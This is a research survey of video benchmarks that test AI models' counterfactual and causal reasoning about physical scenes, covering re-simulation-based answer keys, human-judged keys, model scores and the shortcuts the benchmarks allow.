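A simulated scene has a starting state s, and s′ is a copy of s with one change. The simulator F runs the scene forward, and q looks up whatever the question is about in the result, such as whether a certain ball moves. The model under test gets the clip and the question, and has to work out what F(s′) would contain.

Suppose three balls of equal mass lie along a straight, frictionless track. Ball A moves toward B at 1 metre per second, B rests 2 metres ahead of A, and C rests 3 metres beyond B. The balls are points and their collisions are perfectly elastic, so no kinetic energy is lost. When a moving ball hits one at rest, the moving ball stops and the other leaves at the same speed. A therefore hits B at 2 seconds and stops, and B hits C at 5 seconds.

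B pushes C in the clip, but C would have moved even if B had not been there. Without B, A rolls the full 5 metres, strikes C at 5 seconds and sends it off exactly as in the clip. A model that deletes the events involving B from the list of events in the clip gets this wrong, because B also kept A from reaching C.

| Change | What happens to C |
|---|---|
| None | B strikes it at 5 s |
| B was never there | A strikes it at 5 s |
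| Someone lifts B off the track at 3 s | Nothing, because A stopped when it hit B |
| B is twice as heavy | B strikes it at 6.5 s |

The third row shows why a what-if question has to make clear when the change happens. In the fourth row, B leaves the first collision at two thirds of a metre per second, although the first frame looks the same as before. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, a 2026 test of video generators, alters scenes in four ways: deleting an object, moving it, resizing it or changing its mass. It re-simulates each of the 2,832 altered scenes separately and notes that only a change of mass leaves the opening frame untouched.

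In the second scene, C sits off A's line. The balls now need a little width, because points can only meet head-on. A clips B off-centre and sends it away at 30 degrees to A's path, at cos 30°, or 0.87 metres per second. If C lies 3 metres away in that direction, B hits it at about 5.5 seconds. Without B, A rolls straight on and passes 1.5 metres to the side of C, which never moves. In both scenes B is the only ball that touches C, so a model that answers by looking for whatever pushed C will say both times that C would not have moved without B, which is true only in the second scene.

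### CLEVRER and CRAFT

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark that most later tests of this kind use for comparison. It has 20,000 five-second clips of cubes, spheres and cylinders colliding on a flat table top. No two objects in a clip have the same combination of colour, shape and material, so a question can identify any object by those properties. The simulator runs for seven seconds but each clip shows only the first five, and the last two supply the answers to questions about the future.

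| Type | Questions | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 219,918 | One-word answer |
| Explanatory (what is responsible for an event?) | 33,811 | Up to four options |
| Predictive (what will happen next?) | 14,298 | Two options |
| Counterfactual (what if an object were absent?) | 37,253 | Up to four options |

In the last three question types, any number of options can be right, and the model judges each one separately. Accuracy per option is the share of options judged correctly, while accuracy per question counts a question only if every option is judged correctly. Random guessing scores 50% per option, but it gets a whole four-option question right only one time in sixteen. Across all counterfactual questions, random guessing scores 10.3% per question.

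The best network that Yi and colleagues trained on the whole training set correctly answered 86.4% of the descriptive questions and 25.1% of the counterfactual ones. They also built a system that detects the objects, predicts their paths with a learned simulator and runs a small program on the result to answer the question. This system correctly answered 42.2% of the counterfactual questions, but it needed extra labels for the objects and the logic of the questions.

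CRAFT contains about 57,000 questions on 10,000 clips of two-dimensional scenes with ramps, platforms, buttons and baskets. For each clip, Ates and colleagues re-ran the scene once per object, with that object removed. Some questions need several of these runs, such as whether a grey circle will enter the basket if any one of the other objects is removed.

Ates and colleagues use the same runs to answer the questions about causing, enabling and preventing. If the circle reaches the basket only when the cube is present, the cube either caused or enabled it to do so. To decide which, they check whether the circle was already moving at the start, which they treat as a sign of intention. If it was moving, the cube enabled it to reach the basket, and if it was at rest, the cube caused it to. If the circle reaches the basket only when the cube is absent, the cube prevented it from doing so.

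In CLEVRER, by contrast, an object is responsible for an event if it took part in that event or in any earlier one in the chain leading to it. If ball C rolls out of view after B hits it, B is responsible by this rule. By the rule in CRAFT, B is not a cause of C's movement when all three balls are in line, since C would move without it. The correct answer to a "why" question can therefore differ between the two benchmarks even when the physical events are the same.

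Ates and colleagues also found that people did badly on some what-if questions because a tiny change to the scene led to a very different outcome. They therefore nudged each moving object slightly at random, reran the scenes and dropped every question whose answer changed. People then answered 83.1% of the counterfactual questions correctly.

The models of the time learned little from the videos. In the harder version of CRAFT, where the test clips use layouts absent from training, a small network given only the question scored 56.2% on counterfactual questions, higher than every network that was also given the video. A language model given a written list of the collisions in the clip scored 79.3%. The list covered only what had actually happened, so the model must have answered without a second run of the simulation. It could have checked whether the missing object ever touched the one in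 question. This shortcut works whenever the missing object played no part, but it fails in the example of the three balls in line.

*ContPhy* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to materials that flow and bend, with simulations of liquids running through an hourglass-like device, cloths pulled over objects, ropes on pulleys, and soft balls that bounce or stay dented. Rerunning each scene under several altered conditions gives the answers to questions such as where the orange liquid would end up if one stick were removed. About 20% of the 6,500 questions are counterfactual, and another 11% ask what to change to reach a given goal.

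### How GRIP-V builds and checks its answers

GRIP-V (November 2026) applies re-simulation to a much wider range of scenes. Hanif and colleagues wrote 40 generators, which they call sub-benchmarks, in seven families: mechanics, fluids and light, 3D geometry, hidden objects, spreading events, agents, and rule-following procedures. The scenes include gear trains, jugs pouring into glasses, shell games, rope braids and chess pieces that move simultaneously. Each generator produced 2,500 clips with ten questions per clip, for a total of one million questions. The questions follow the five-rung ladder from direct observation to counterfactuals, and for the counterfactual questions the program re-runs the entire altered scene.

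A mistake in a generator would produce thousands of wrong answers, so every sub-benchmark has a validator, a second program that rebuilds each scene from its stored settings and recomputes the answers, using a different method where possible. For the flooding scenes, for example, the generator simulates the flow, while the validator sorts the sections by depth. For 26 of the sub-benchmarks, a further check compares a sample of the drawn frames with the stored state. The validators found no mismatches in the released set and caught all 120 wrong answers that Hanif and colleagues planted as a test. Validation is weaker for four sub-benchmarks, where the validator shares simulation code with the generator and could repeat its mistakes.

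### How models did on each rung

The best of the eleven open-weight models answered 55.6% of 100,000 questions correctly, compared with 28.1% for the constant-answer baseline. The table gives the baseline-adjusted scores of seven of these models on each rung, ordered by score on counterfactual questions.

| Model | Observation | Relations | Measurement | Several steps | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
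| Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL | 40.6 | 30.9 | 16.0 | 18.1 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.8 | 55.0 | 25.4 | 30.3 | 15.4 |
| Molmo2-8B | 44.4 | 33.9 | 19.3 | 18.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 57.5 | 44.7 | 18.2 | 21.6 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.3 | 44.6 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| Reka-Edge-2603 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.8 | 39.3 | 14.4 | 11.3 | −1.2 |

Eight of the eleven models are within 6 points of the baseline on counterfactual questions. The exceptions are Nemotron, Qwen3.6-27B and Molmo2, at 13 to 16 points. Much of the drop in accuracy comes earlier, between relation questions, such as which way a gear turns, and measurement questions, such as which gear is slowest. A model that cannot measure the speeds in the clip is unlikely to work out what they would have been under other conditions.

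Gemma-4-31B's negative score is partly due to formatting, because 15.7% of its replies did not begin with an option letter and so counted as wrong. Excluding those replies raises its overall accuracy from 44.8% to 53.2%.

Three people answered 7,720 of the same questions and got 91.2% right, compared with 61.1% for the best model on that subset. On the counterfactual questions they got 84.2%, against 45.0% for the best model. Only one person answered each question, and nearly all of the 7,720 questions come from 15 of the 40 sub-benchmarks. The reported median time per clip was 8.9 seconds, which is hardly longer than the average clip and far too short to watch it and answer ten questions, so it may cover only part of the work. The human scores vary between sub-benchmarks as one would expect of real answers, from 100% on a balance scale to 68.6% on a race between rolling objects, but it is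 unclear under what conditions people answered.

### The last frame, shuffled frames and broken rules

Hanif and colleagues repeated 10,000 of the questions with only the last frame of each clip, and a separate test compared 16 frames in order with the same 16 shuffled. The last frame is a sensible choice because the generators avoid questions that the end state would answer.

| Model | Full clip | Last frame only | 16 frames in order | 16 frames shuffled |
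|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.2 | 15.6 | | |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 22.3 | 7.6 | | |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.9 | 8.8 | 23.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 29.4 | | 28.0 | 17.5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 26.0 | 19.8 | | |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 11.8 | 10.2 | | |
| Gemma-4-12B | 15.4 | | 14.7 | 13.2 |

(All scores are adjusted for the baseline. Blank cells are conditions that Hanif and colleagues did not run.)

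Three models lose 14 to 15 points without the earlier frames, and two lose about 10 when the frames are shuffled, so the stronger models use the motion. Molmo2 keeps three quarters of its adjusted score when given a single frame. The loss from shuffling may understate how much the models rely on frame order, because every clip has a clock in the corner that a model could use to put the frames back in order. Leaving out the questions that mention the clock barely changes the result, but the clock is still visible in the clips for the remaining questions.

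In three sub-benchmarks, some clips contain exactly one event that breaks the rules. A chess piece makes an illegal move, water enters a section of a flooded landscape that it could not yet have reached, or one shape in a symmetrical picture differs from its partners. After an illegal move or an impossible flow, the scene continues normally from the altered state. The model must detect whether a clip contains a violation and, if so, locate it.

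Of the 301 questions of this kind, 97 come from clips with a violation. Hanif and colleagues score detection with F1, a measure that falls both when a model misses violations and when it raises false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The models' F1 scores ranged from 23.0 to 47.2 out of 100, all below the 48.7 that a model would get by reporting a violation in every clip (97 hits, 204 false alarms and no misses). The two highest-scoring models came close to this strategy and correctly judged fewer than one in five of the clips that had no violation. Three others nearly always reported no violation. They were right on 83% to 87% of the clips that had none, but did not name the offending piece in any of the 25 illegal chess moves.

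### Rebuilding the filmed scene as a simulation

A system could answer what-if questions the way the benchmark's own program does if it could recover the starting state from the video. The system in *PhysMind* (August 2026) tries this with existing tools and no training on the benchmark. One tool outlines each object and tracks it through the clip, and others estimate its distance, shape, position and orientation in every frame. The system then searches for the starting speeds, friction, bounciness and mass ratios that make simulated paths match those in the video. It does all this once per clip, before it receives any question. For a counterfactual, a language model picks the object to remove, the simulator re-runs the scene, and the language model answers from the resulting collisions.

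A system can't determine all of these numbers from a clip. A collision shows only the ratio of the two masses, and if two objects never touch, the clip doesn't show how they compare. Removing an object often makes such a pair collide for the first time, as it did with A and C, and the system then has to use values from objects that look similar. So even a system that reconstructs the clip perfectly needs some general knowledge to answer a what-if question.

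*Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea with a system that chooses how to model each scene and corrects itself when the simulation does not match the video. The two papers share several authors and use the same 1,000 CLEVRER clips. The figures below are per-question accuracy in per cent.

| System | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
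| Random guessing | 7.2 | 25.4 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash without the video | 27.0 | 24.7 | 10.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.3 | 42.7 | 16.6 | 34.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.9 | 61.8 | 25.4 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.2 | 85.7 | 51.3 | 67.2 |
| PhysMind | 77.0 | 67.0 | 70.6 | 72.6 |
| Asking the World | 83.9 | 88.6 | 75.2 | 80.8 |

Both systems use Gemini 3 Flash as their language model. PhysMind scores 38.23 points higher than that model answering directly and 5.31 points higher than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 received eight still frames per clip, while the Gemini models received the video. PhysMind's lead over GPT-5.5 comes entirely from the counterfactual questions, since GPT-5.5 scores 18.75 points higher on prediction.

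In the blind row, Gemini 3 Flash sees only the text. It scores about 20 points above guessing on explanatory questions but no better than guessing on counterfactual ones. At least for this model, then, answering from text alone seems to inflate scores on CLEVRER's explanatory questions but not on its counterfactual ones.

The advantage of simulation shrinks when the scene is harder to rebuild. On Physion++, which tests hidden properties such as mass and friction, PhysMind gained only 8.08 points over direct answering. On ContPhy's counterfactual questions, GPT-5.5 answered 69.5% correctly without a simulator, while Zeng and colleagues' system answered 63.0% correctly with one. Gemini 3 Flash scored 23.2% on those questions both with and without the video.

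### Where direct answering fails

To answer a what-if question, a model has to see the objects and their paths, apply the change, and work out what follows. Two experiments separate the first step from the others by giving Gemini 3 Flash the results of the visual tools but no simulator. On 100 CLEVRER scenes, PhysMind's language model answered 16.2% of the counterfactual questions correctly with the recovered paths alone and 71.9% with the simulator. On prediction questions, it did about as well with the paths alone (61.4%) as with the simulator (60.0%). Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern on their 100 scenes. Accuracy on counterfactual questions was 9.7% with the visual information alone, the same as random guessing, and 70.8% once the system had built and run a simulation, even without correcting it.

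The three-ball scene shows why the paths alone are not enough to answer a counterfactual question. A's recorded path ends 2 metres along the track, so it gives no information about A's motion beyond that point.

The simulation also has to be accurate. Replacing PhysMind's exact formulas for motion with a step-by-step approximation cut overall accuracy on the 100 scenes from 73.1% to 30.8%, below the roughly 35% that Gemini 3 Flash got by answering directly. The PhysMind paper traces over 90% of the full system's 117 errors to building the scene, such as a missed contact or a slightly wrong path, and few to reading the result.

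These ablations all use one fairly small model. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tests 30 models, including the newest from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on a related task. Each item is a still picture of a contraption of ramps, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes, with small figures standing in its way. The model is asked an intervention question, namely who dies if one of the figures pushes a ball, and a simulator supplies the correct answer. The 854 items form 427 pairs, and the two items in each pair differ in a single measurement. In one pair, a counterweight is 1.25 grid squares wide in one picture and 1.5 in the other, which determines whether a spiked seesaw tips onto a person.

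Ferrara also gave the models hints in stages, up to the exact calculation that decides the outcome, with the numbers filled in. The table shows results on a subset of 124 items. The first two columns show accuracy on the one person whose fate differs between the twin pictures, where a model that gives the same answer for both scores 50%. The last two show the share of pairs in which the model got everyone's fate right in both pictures.

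| Model | That person, no hint | That person, with the calculation | Both pictures, no hint | Both pictures, with the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 72 | 82 | 34 | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71 | 92 | 34 | 56 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 70 | 83 | 34 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69 | 85 | 24 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 91 | 13 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 57 | 90 | 16 | 52 |

Current frontier models are therefore clearly better than chance on these questions, but still unreliable. Difficulty reading the images explains little of this unreliability. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates in text changed the unaided accuracy of three Claude models by at most 6 points. Pointing out the key step made little difference to two of the three. Giving the models the calculation written out raised all three to between 79% and 91%, so they could usually carry it out but had not come up with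 it themselves.

However, the last hint provides speeds and thresholds that the picture doesn't show, as well as a method, so some of the improvement may come from having those numbers. Ferrara did not measure how well the models could estimate them on their own. There is also no human score for comparison. The models worked without software tools, and one that could write and run its own simulation might do much better.

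In the VSTAT experiment with transcripts, by contrast, seeing was the hard part, because once the model knows which way a die rolled, it only has to apply one simple rule at each step. To answer a what-if question near a tipping point, a model needs a speed, a mass or a distance, and must then compare it with a threshold. Whether seeing or reasoning fails first depends on the question, and a low score on a counterfactual benchmark does not by itself show which one failed.

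A rough simulation can help some models answer counterfactual questions. In *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (Wang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026), an image model edited the opening frame, a video generator continued from it, and a VLM read the answer off the generated clip. On counterfactual questions about the liquid hourglass, this beat written reasoning by 10 points with Gemini 3 Pro and by 17 with a much smaller model. Written reasoning was 27 points better on questions about the properties of bouncing balls, because the original clip already shows those properties and a generated one adds no new evidence about them.

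### What a simulated answer depends on

The simulator's answers are exact only for the world it simulates. GRIP-V's clips are clean and mostly two-dimensional, with plain backgrounds, and Hanif and colleagues warn against reading its scores as a measure of understanding real video. Evidence from filmed scenes is limited. Zeng and colleagues recorded 60 clips of billiards, toy cars and bouncing balls, with one question each. Their system got 85% of the billiards counterfactuals right, but that is only 17 of 20 questions.

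Some answers also depend on the simulation's conventions. In GRIP-V, a jug told to pour more than it holds pours what is left, and a fixed rule divides flood water among the lower neighbours. In DominoBench, any moving solid that touches a person kills them, and people never stop a moving object. A model with a good grasp of real physics could give answers that differ from those the rules produce. Ferrara states the rules in every prompt, and removed 73 of the 500 pairs because a figure died although the drawing showed no contact.

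Ferrara, like Ates and colleagues, dropped scenes in which a slight change to the physics altered the outcome. This makes the answer key reliable, but neither test shows whether a model can identify outcomes that are too sensitive to small changes to predict.

GRIP-V's near-baseline counterfactual scores are a fair measure of how the tested models answer without step-by-step reasoning, but they probably underestimate what the models could do with it. Hanif and colleagues tested only open-weight models, switched off their extended reasoning where they could, and limited each reply to 16 tokens, which is too few to write down the altered scene and follow it step by step. Molmo2 succeeded at the shell game only after it had learned to write down the path first. On CLEVRER, GPT-5.5 could reason before it replied, and it answered half of the counterfactual questions correctly.

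CLEVRER's clips and questions have been public since 2019, so newer models may have trained on them, but GRIP-V and DominoBench can generate fresh scenes from new random seeds.

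## Causal and what-if questions settled by human judgement

For real footage, the answer to a what-if question is whatever the people who write and check the question agree on. Prediction questions have more reliable answers, because a designer can cut the clip short and get the answer from the part the model never sees.

Agreement does not show how people reached their answer. Ten people may agree that the glass would have fallen because they all judged its speed, or because they all know that glasses near edges tend to fall. In the second case, the answer key reflects common sense, and a model with the same common sense gets the question right without following the clip.

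Questions about why people act pose another difficulty because a clip does not show their reasons. One question in CaST-Bench asks how customers in a shop know where to line up for the checkout. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they follow the arrows on the floor. According to the answer key, they look at where other customers are already queuing, and Zhang and colleagues explain that the arrows point to product sections. Viewers can tell from the footage where the arrows lead, but not what a shopper noticed.

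### From a clip to an answer key

Foss, Evans and colleagues at Meta documented the whole process of building *CausalVQA*. They chose 298 first-person videos of people cooking, climbing, repairing bikes and playing ball games. Three annotators watched each video, and each wrote three to five questions with answers and marked the footage a viewer would need to answer them. A vision-language model then drafted wrong options from the footage. A language model, Llama 3.1-70B, polished these options and replaced question wording that hinted at the answers.

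Every question has two versions. The second rewords the wrong options and reorders all the options, and a model scores only if it gets both versions right. The team also ran Llama 3.1-70B on the questions without the video and removed every question it answered correctly in both versions, about 39% of the total. This removes fewer good questions than the usual filter, because random guessing among five options gets both versions right only 4% of the time.

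Two reviewers per version then looked for wrong answers, ambiguous wording and questions whose answers people could guess, and the team dropped about half of the remaining items. Next, 273 people who were new to the project took the test, with 15 answering each version. The team discarded another 14% of the items because the most common human answer did not match the answer key. The finished benchmark has 793 pairs of questions on clips averaging 25 seconds.

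Because of that last step, the answer counted as correct is always the one people chose most often. A model that always predicted the most common answer would score 100%, even if that answer got the physics wrong. On the questions that *CausalVQA* labels hard, only 37% to 70% of people chose the answer in the key.

Rewording the wrong options does not remove every clue in the text, because the correct option keeps its wording in both versions. In the team's example of the method, which shows a football player about to move, all four wrong options give a purpose, such as moving forward to kick the ball. The correct option says only that the person will turn to the right next, so it stands out in either version. The blind filter catches such clues only if Llama already responds to them. It misses clues that a model would first have to learn, as in the audit by Brown and colleagues.

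Zhang and colleagues try to give each what-if question in CaST-Bench a single correct answer. The question must change one thing, and the answer must be the most direct result, before anyone in the scene has time to react. One question asks what would have happened if a person in a black jacket had not looked ahead. According to the key, they would have walked into the path of the moving car. Another option is that they would have walked directly into the path of the silver car, which is the same event because the silver car is the one moving. The overlap arises because Zhang and colleagues make some distractors by having a language model change one detail in each existing option. People answered 91.9% of the benchmark correctly, so such cases are probably uncommon.

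### What people and models scored

Besides descriptive and counterfactual questions, *CausalVQA* has three other types. Anticipation questions ask what happens next. Planning questions ask which steps lead to a goal, or why someone takes a step. Hypothetical questions ask what else could happen in such a scene, and depend less on particular events than counterfactual questions do.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. For "both", a model must answer both versions correctly to score, and for "single", each version is scored separately. The blind model is Qwen2.5-72B, a language model that the team had not used for filtering.

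| Type | Pairs | Blind model, both | Gemini 2.5 Flash, both | Gemini 2.5 Flash, single | People, single | People with the last frame only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 288 | 25.0 | 76.0 | 84.2 | 90.6 | 73.8 |
| Planning | 141 | 28.4 | 68.8 | 75.9 | 84.0 | 70.8 |
| Anticipation | 208 | 18.8 | 45.2 | 57.2 | 83.5 | 71.6 |
| Hypothetical | 67 | 25.4 | 52.2 | 66.4 | 75.9 | 71.3 |
| Counterfactual | 89 | 34.8 | 49.5 | 61.8 | 76.6 | 69.2 |
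| All | 793 | 25.1 | 61.7 | 71.6 | 84.8 | 71.8 |

Foss and colleagues report a gap of more than 22 points between people and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the six models they tested. That figure compares the model's score on both versions of a question with a human score on single versions, because no person answered both. When people and the model are scored the same way, the gap is 13 points overall, 15 on counterfactual questions and 26 on anticipation, by far the widest. These gaps are still slightly too large, because the team had removed the questions on which most people disagreed with the answer key. Gemini 2.5 Flash also worked from ten frames with its extended reasoning switched off, so newer systems would probably do better.

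The what-if questions depend least on the events in the clip. When 87 other people saw only the last frame, accuracy fell by 17 points on descriptive questions, but by only 7 on counterfactual and 5 on hypothetical ones. The blind model did best on counterfactual questions, getting 31 of 89 pairs right, compared with 44 for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the video. A model that read the options consistently but guessed the answer would get about 18, so some of the blind model's success must come from the text, although the sample is small.

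One of the benchmark's own examples suggests why. A counterfactual question about a basketball player asks whether another ball would be available if the current one got away. A viewer only has to spot the second ball, so the question tests perception, and the player's movements don't affect the answer. By the definitions used for the glass, it is closer to an intervention question.

The difficulty labels also need some care. On hard descriptive questions, people who saw one frame scored 67.7%, while those who saw the whole clip scored 59.0%. Seeing less of the clip is unlikely to have helped. The team called a question hard when the people who saw the whole clip did badly on it, so some of those low scores were bad luck that a new group did not repeat.

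A single answer key also doesn't show how much people disagreed. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025) instead compared models' judgements with people's on whether block towers are stable and how strongly one thing caused another. Some models interpreted the pictures well but still fell short of people on both. Human judgement is a natural standard for causal strength, which has no other measure, but a weaker one for block towers, whose stability doesn't depend on what people expect.

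### Asking for the evidence

A test can also ask a model to show the evidence for its answer. CaST-Bench requires a box around each person or object for every second that it is relevant. The 2,066 questions come from 1,015 clips of everyday scenes in which several people do different things. Gemini 2.5 Pro described each person and object, and seven annotators corrected the descriptions. Gemini then drafted the questions, answers and chains of evidence, and people reviewed them.

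To check that a chain was complete, Zhang and colleagues blacked out every region it listed and gave the masked clip to a vision-language model, which could also answer that it was unable to tell. If the model still chose the right answer, they discarded the question, because either the chain had missed something or the question had a shortcut. About 40% of the drafts survived this test, a text-only filter and the human review. The test is stricter than a blind test because it also catches answers that a model can get from the background. It does not hide all motion, though, since a black box moving across the screen still shows that something moved.

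The benchmark sorts its questions into four types, and all four models with published results by type did worst on counterfactual questions. Guessing would score 16.7%.

| Model | Explanation | Inferred description | Prediction | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.8 | 55.0 | 51.4 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 49.2 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.4 | 45.4 | 44.3 | 31.3 |
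| GLM-4.1V-9B | 39.4 | 45.5 | 42.8 | 29.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the much smaller Qwen model by 14 points on explanations but only 3 on counterfactuals. The simplest explanation is that all four models reason poorly about alternatives, but the counterfactual questions may also have less settled answers. On *CausalVQA*, people were least accurate on the two what-if types. Zhang and colleagues give a human score only for CaST-Bench as a whole, so we can't tell whether people also do worse on its counterfactuals.

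The models' errors support the worry about common sense. Across the board, the models most often chose distractors written from the question alone, and least often chose those that described irrelevant things in the clip.

Locating the evidence had little to do with choosing the right option. A correct answer counts as faithful if the model's evidence overlaps the true evidence by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a lenient threshold. GPT-5 scored 46.3% and gave faithful answers to 12.7% of the questions. InternVL-3.5-30B scored nearly as well, at 44.5%, but gave faithful answers to only 0.5%.

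Zhang and colleagues also gave some models the correct chain of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.0% when it answered directly, 50.3% when it first wrote out its own evidence, and 75.6% when it was given the correct chain. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 40.9%, 41.1% and 59.7% in the same three conditions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that building the chain is the main bottleneck.

The gain probably overstates how much better the models would reason if they attended to the right parts of the clip. A language model removed statements that gave the answer away, but a chain of evidence still picks out the two or three things that matter in a crowded clip. For example, when the question is why a child on a balance bike stops, the evidence is that a person crouches beside the child and handles the child's shoe while the child stays still. Anyone who reads that can answer without the video. Testing the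 models with the evidence but without the clip would show how much of the gain comes from the text alone.

### Scoring the reasoning against a causal graph

CausalPhys, the benchmark in *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning*, compares a model's explanation in words with a diagram. It has 3,062 questions about images and clips of at most five seconds. Ten annotators with scientific or technical training wrote the questions and drew a causal graph for each. The nodes are objects, their attributes and events, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly causes the second. For a glass stopped by a hand, arrows might run from the hand to the contact, then to the glass's speed, then to the glass stopping.

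The model writes a rationale of up to eight sentences and then gives its answer. A second language model, the judge, reads only the rationale and decides, for each node and arrow, whether the rationale states it. The main measure of causal reasoning is:

relation awareness = arrows that the rationale states / all arrows in the graph

A similar ratio, entity faithfulness, is the share of nodes that the rationale mentions. The best open model, InternVL3-78B, answered 59.2% of the questions correctly, mentioned 69.7% of the nodes and stated 30.5% of the arrows. GPT-4o's figures were 58.9%, 68.0% and 27.6%. The benchmark's designers conclude that models recognise the things in a scene but fail to connect them.

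The low figures for arrows also reflect how the test works. The judge is instructed to reject any link that the rationale leaves implicit, and the model is not told which links count. Most people would say that the glass stopped because a hand blocked it, without mentioning its speed. That explanation is correct but would miss two of the three arrows. Another annotator might reasonably draw a graph with more steps or fewer. The paper refers to an appendix for figures on annotator agreement, but that appendix gives none. Human explanations scored in the same way would show what a good result looks like, but the published results include none.

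Accuracy on CausalPhys hardly varies with the type of question. GPT-4o scored 58.9% on perception, 60.1% on anticipation, 57.1% on intervention and 58.8% on choosing an action to reach a goal. CausalPhys classes the last type as counterfactual reasoning, although those questions ask what someone should do next rather than what would have happened.

To test whether a rationale that matches the graph affects the model's answer, the designers trained three versions of a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, on 2,765 of the questions and tested them on the other 297. The first learned from the answers alone, the second from answers and free-form rationales, and the third from answers and rationales that GPT-4o had written from the graphs.

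| Training | Accuracy | Nodes mentioned | Arrows stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Answers only | 67.6 | 32.5 | 9.1 |
| Free-form rationales | 65.7 | 42.8 | 20.8 |
| Rationales from the graphs | 70.7 | 59.7 | 25.5 |

Training on answers alone raised accuracy by 14 points, but the share of the graph's arrows stated in the model's rationales fell by more than half. The designers call the resulting model a guesser, though it may have learned to write less without reasoning any worse. Either way, a model's answers can improve while its rationales move further from the graph, so the rationales are not a reliable record of how it reached those answers. Some of the accuracy gain may also come from patterns that the training and test questions share.

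The training on graphs rewarded rationales that resembled the graphs, and the rationales became more like them. The graph-trained model was 3 points more accurate than the model trained on answers alone, a difference of about nine of the 297 test questions, which could be chance. The designers also tested the graph-trained model on *PhysBench* (2025), a separate test of physical understanding with more than 10,000 items, and its score rose from 58.3% to 62.3%. They don't report a *PhysBench* score for the model trained on answers alone, so the gain may have nothing to do with the graphs.

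Several checks support the judge. In one, covering 320 questions, a newer judge model and a trained person agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The judge can therefore assess a rationale about as well as a person can. This doesn't show whether the model being tested used its rationale, since a model can settle on an answer early and write a justification that fits it. A direct test would alter one link in the rationale, for example by saying that the hand missed the glass, and see whether the answer changed. The CaST-Bench experiment with the true evidence comes closest to this, but it shows only that models respond to a chain they are given, not that they rely on the chains they write themselves.

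### What-if questions beside perception questions

*PhysBench* tested 75 vision-language models and found them good at common sense, but they struggled to understand the physical world. It groups its questions by subject, so it gives no separate score for counterfactuals. Before extra training, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 73.0% on relationships between objects, 61.7% on their properties, 54.1% on scenes and 50.6% on dynamics. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) object in *PhysVista* that models can answer some PhysBench questions from the wording without seeing the video.

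Their own benchmark uses real and AI-generated clips, has separate scores for perception, prediction and counterfactuals, and includes recent models. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of the 16 models and the average over all 16.

| Model | Spatial layout | Size ratios | Order of events | Mechanism | Prediction | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.5 | 35.0 | 90.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 49.6 |
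| GPT-6 Sol | 81.0 | 35.0 | 82.7 | 77.6 | 46.7 | 44.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.5 | 31.7 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 40.0 | 38.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.0 | 25.0 | 52.0 | 68.8 | 48.2 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.0 | 23.3 | 57.3 | 54.7 | 28.9 | 26.9 |
| Average of 16 | 79.6 | 28.9 | 66.3 | 63.2 | 39.2 | 35.9 |

The models do much worse on counterfactual questions than on questions about where things are, but their lowest average is for judging the relative size of two objects, which takes no causal reasoning. Some of the wrong options for prediction and counterfactual questions differ from the right one only in degree, such as whether an object stops before a mark or exactly at it. A model that measures poorly will miss these even if it understands what the change would do. Scores on GRIP-V similarly fell sharply once questions required measurement.

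Newer models have improved mostly on the reasoning tasks. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5.5, accuracy rose by 39 points on ordering events, 10 on prediction and 13 on counterfactuals, but did not change on spatial layout. The percentages imply only about 119 counterfactual questions, so Claude Opus 5.5's 5-point lead over GPT-6 Sol on them could be due to chance.

Peng and colleagues argue that counterfactuals should be harder than predictions, but the results support this only weakly. Nine of the 16 models did worse on counterfactuals, and seven did better. The correct answers were also produced differently for the two types. For a prediction, Peng and colleagues held back the end of the clip and took the answer from it. For a counterfactual, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the main event, and the question changed the setting, for example from an icy surface to a cobbled road. Their procedure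 then generated and ranked four possible outcomes, and people checked the highest-ranked one as the candidate answer. When the clip itself was generated, the counterfactual was not an alternative to any real event. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped write the questions but had no visible advantage, answering only 38.7% of them correctly.

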